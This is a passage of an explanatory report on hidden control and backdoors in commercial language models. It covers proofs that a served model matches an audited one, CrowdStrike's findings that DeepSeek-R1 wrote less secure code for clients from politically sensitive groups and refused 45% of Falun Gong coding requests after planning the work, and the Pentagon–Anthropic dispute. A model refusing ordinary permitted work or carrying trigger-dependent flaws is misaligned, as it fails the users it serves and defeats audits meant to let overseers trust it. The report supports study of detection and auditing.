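An inspection is of little use to customers if the vendor then serves them a different model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing. An auditor could send the same prompts to the inspected model and the live service and compare the answers. If the vendor diverts a random 1% of requests to another model, and the auditor can recognise the difference, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted request. But a dishonest vendor could divert only requests that contain a trigger,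 which the auditor's prompts would not contain.

Cryptography can close this gap by covering every answer. After the inspection, the vendor publishes a fingerprint of the weights W,

c = H(W, r),

where r is a random number and H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. With each answer y to a prompt x, the vendor sends a proof that it knows some W and r that match the fingerprint, and that the model with those weights gives the answer y to x. A type of proof called a zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing anything else about the weights. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the proof must also cover the random numbers, or the vendor could generate many answers and send the one it preferred.

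In the loan example, this would expose a supplier that kept its signature check in a separate filter, because the inspected model would not have approved Ana's application and the supplier could not prove that it had. If the check was inside the weights, her approval would come with a valid proof. The proof shows only that the inspected model made the decision, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that the inspection missed.

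Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer, so a vendor is unlikely to attach one to every reply from a large language model. A signed statement from an enclave needs much less computing power but depends on the security of the chip. Either method must also cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. A fingerprint would reveal every change, even harmless ones. A vendor that updates its model weekly would therefore need an auditor who can examine each new version quickly, perhaps by focusing on what changed since the last one.

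## Accusations against vendors: DeepSeek and Anthropic

A suspected backdoor in a vendor's model is much harder to judge than one planted for an experiment, because the vendor's training records are secret. The accusations against DeepSeek and Anthropic came without proof of a backdoor. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because it thought the company could disable or alter models that the military was using.

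### Insecure code for a client in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the downloaded 671-billion-parameter model, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app or API. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They instructed the model to act as a helpful assistant that generates code, and varied the client the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no client, and ran every task five times with each, which gave 30,250 answers. A second language model scored how secure each answer was.

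The client was irrelevant to the tasks and should have made no difference. R1's answers were insecure 19% of the time when no client was mentioned, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In its summary, CrowdStrike reports a relative increase of "up to 50%". The increase here is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original rate.

Each version produced only 250 answers, so the difference amounts to about 20 insecure answers. If the answers were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among the 120 versions compared with the plain one. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The pattern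 is more persuasive than the single figure, because chance increases would be no more likely for subjects that are sensitive in China than for others. The total of 121 versions suggests that the researchers combined Tibet with 12 different settings, which would make 3,000 answers. An average over all of these would be much better evidence than the one example.

Scoring errors could also have affected the results. A human checked 85 of the answers, and the scoring model identified insecure code with 91% accuracy. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference, but the scoring model could create a false one if the word "Tibet" in the code influenced it. Removing such words before scoring would rule this out. CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but gives their rates of insecure code only for the plain instruction, so readers cannot check whether those models also did worse for Tibetan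 clients.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group, using several sensitive terms in the request. The site worked, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. They repeated the request several times, and every site had severe flaws. In 35% of the attempts, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

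R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning traces often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Because the researchers ran the model without external filters, this behaviour must come from the weights. CrowdStrike called it an "intrinsic kill switch", and the trade press repeated the phrase in articles such as *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (Bushell-Embling, 2025). CrowdStrike had found a trained refusal that needs no outside signal, so the term is misleading in suggesting that DeepSeek can turn the model off remotely.

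### A planted trigger or a side effect?

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the results, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to respond negatively to certain groups. R1 could then have learned to associate those groups' names with bad things in general, and have behaved worse in unrelated tasks whenever the names appeared. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere.

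Another, simpler possibility is that when a name brings the model close to refusing, it uses its reasoning to decide whether to help and then does the work carelessly. The traces provide some support for this, since R1 sometimes considered whether helping Falun Gong would break its policies before turning to the technical problem.

Further tests could help to separate a side effect from a planted trigger.

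| Evidence | A planted trigger would suggest | A side effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | A sharp difference between chosen words and close substitutes | A gradual effect across related subjects |
| Other tasks | Normal quality outside coding | Worse translations or summaries too |
| Type of flaw | Working code with a flaw the planter can exploit | Mixed flaws, including code that does not run |
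| Training data | Examples that pair the names with insecure code | Political answers but no such examples |

The third row already offers a little evidence. When R1 wrote payment software for a bank in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code and handled users' data unsafely, but the result was not valid code in the language requested. A saboteur would want the customer to install the program, so broken code would be a poor choice. The open administrator's page would also be a poor choice because it is easy to notice. But a saboteur who wanted to be able to deny it might prefer to make ordinary-looking mistakes slightly more often.

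Someone who planted a backdoor carefully could imitate most of what the right-hand column describes. The first row is particularly weak, because Microsoft found that parts or misspellings of a planted trigger often work too. Training data would be the best evidence, but it could mislead if an outsider had poisoned it without DeepSeek's knowledge. To establish intent, an investigator would also need internal messages or records of who added the examples and why.

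Outsiders could at least test whether the innocent explanation is possible by training an unrelated open-weight model on politically restricted answers that contain no code, then measuring whether its code gets worse for Tibetan clients. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that the resulting model often had even stronger biases than R1. Repeating that training with and without the political answers would show whether those answers cause the effect.

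Open weights allowed CrowdStrike to rule out an external filter and read the model's full reasoning, and they allow anyone with enough computing power to run new tests on the same model. CrowdStrike published its list of clients but not its 50 coding tasks, so another team would have to write its own. Its results would also show whether the effect depends on the choice of tasks. But, as with Cylance, researchers cannot tell from the weights why the vendor trained the model as it did.

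The cause matters less to a customer than the size of the effect. At CrowdStrike's rates, a client identified to R1 as Tibetan who requested 1,000 pieces of code would get about 272 insecure ones, compared with 190 for a client whose prompts included no identifying details. Both clients should have the code reviewed. CrowdStrike also advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, since a general benchmark would not mention their name, location or clients.

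### What the Pentagon feared from Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and later used the Claude Gov versions built for them. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. After the dispute became public, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

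The government's technical case was thin. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it consisted of a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its restrictions had been violated. He argued that the Pentagon would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He did not explain in the memo how Anthropic would access a model on the Pentagon's systems.

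Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two executives:

- Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or its contractor, and afterwards cannot access, alter or shut it down.
- A deployed model does not change by itself. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot change the model's answers.
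- The restrictions on military use are terms in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed over time. On 17 March Michael told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut off the Pentagon's use of it before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and said access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's true concern.

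Judge Rita Lin accepted Anthropic's account because nobody disputed it. This is normal in a civil case, but an undisputed account is weaker evidence than an inspection by independent engineers. Still, the Pentagon could examine its own systems and had a strong reason to report any hidden connection it found. It told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

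The fear of a poisoned update is more technically plausible. The Pentagon tests new versions with prompts that resemble real tasks and compares the answers with those of other models and people. Such tests can find ordinary faults but could easily miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. The government submitted no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and that argument would also have applied to its other suppliers. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, and the only difference it saw was that it no longer trusted the company.

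### Control over hosted and installed models

Michael's memo described the control a vendor has over a model on its own servers, while Anthropic described a model installed where the company could not access it. A vendor loses some kinds of control after such an installation but keeps others.

| What a dishonest vendor could do | Model on the vendor's servers | Model on the customer's own system |
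|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and answers | Yes, unless the service has special protection | Only if the software sends them back |
| Cut the customer off | Yes, immediately | Not if the system runs without contacting the vendor |
| Change the model or its hidden instructions | Yes, even for one customer | Only when the customer installs a new version |
| Block or alter particular answers | Yes, with filters it can change at any time | Only with filters supplied in advance |
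| Train in refusals or a backdoor before delivery | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's commercial service has some of the controls in the middle column. It can detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem, and records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contain no sign that the agency suspected malice. A vendor can therefore use its control over the service to help a customer, but the customer cannot stop the vendor from using that control in other ways.

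Installation on a cloud provider's computers falls between the two columns. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, so it had to trust whoever ran the computers, rather than Anthropic, with every prompt.

The last row matters most for backdoors. A model whose weights never change can still behave differently when its input changes, as the models in *Sleeper Agents* did when the prompt gave a different year. R1's refusals show that a downloaded model keeps its trained behaviour, even when that behaviour works against the customer. Anthropic's lack of access is therefore a good answer to the fear of a remote off switch. It cannot rule out a backdoor planted before delivery, though the government had no evidence of one.

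A customer with an installed model can decide when to replace it. Refusing every update would keep out a poisoned one, but the customer would also miss repairs and improvements. With each new version, the customer has to decide again whether to trust the vendor.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August 2026 she ruled that the law referred to covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond.

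The government's behaviour weakened its claim that it feared sabotage. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

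The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that manipulation does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness".

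Both results stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to keep treating the surviving designation as binding, despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it.

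The appeals court did not find that Claude has a backdoor. Its reported reasoning concerns restrictions that Anthropic openly admits to building in, whereas a backdoor is hidden from the customer. An army can reasonably refuse to buy a model that might decline an order at a critical moment, even if the vendor has fully disclosed this. But a label that covers both open restrictions and secret sabotage is a poor guide to hidden control. Most commercial language models are trained to refuse some requests, so on this reading the government could apply the label to many vendors without suspecting any of them of deception.

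### Has a vendor been shown to have planted a backdoor?

Neither dispute established that a commercial vendor deliberately planted a backdoor in a model it sold, and neither did the other incidents involving real products. Cylance's weakness was apparently an accident, the malicious models on Hugging Face hid their instructions in chat templates, and Moonshot is accused of substituting another company's model, which does not require a backdoor.

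How reassuring this is depends on how likely a backdoor would be to come to light. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain model has one, and that outsiders would have exposed it by now with probability d. If they have exposed nothing, the chance becomes

P = 0.01 × (1 − d) / (0.01 × (1 − d) + 0.99).

If d is 90%, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If d is 5%, it falls only to 0.95%, so the customer has learned almost nothing from the lack of an exposure.

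For closed models, d is probably low, because someone has to encounter the trigger, notice that the answer is wrong, and show that the fault was deliberate. A vendor that hosts the model can replace it before anyone investigates, while R1's weights remain available to anyone who kept a copy. A backdoor that its planter never uses may leave no incident to investigate.

This is not evidence that vendors plant backdoors. A company that planted one would need its staff to keep the secret, and it could lose most of its customers if caught. A vendor that hosts its model also has little need for a backdoor in the weights, because it can change the answers on its servers at any time.
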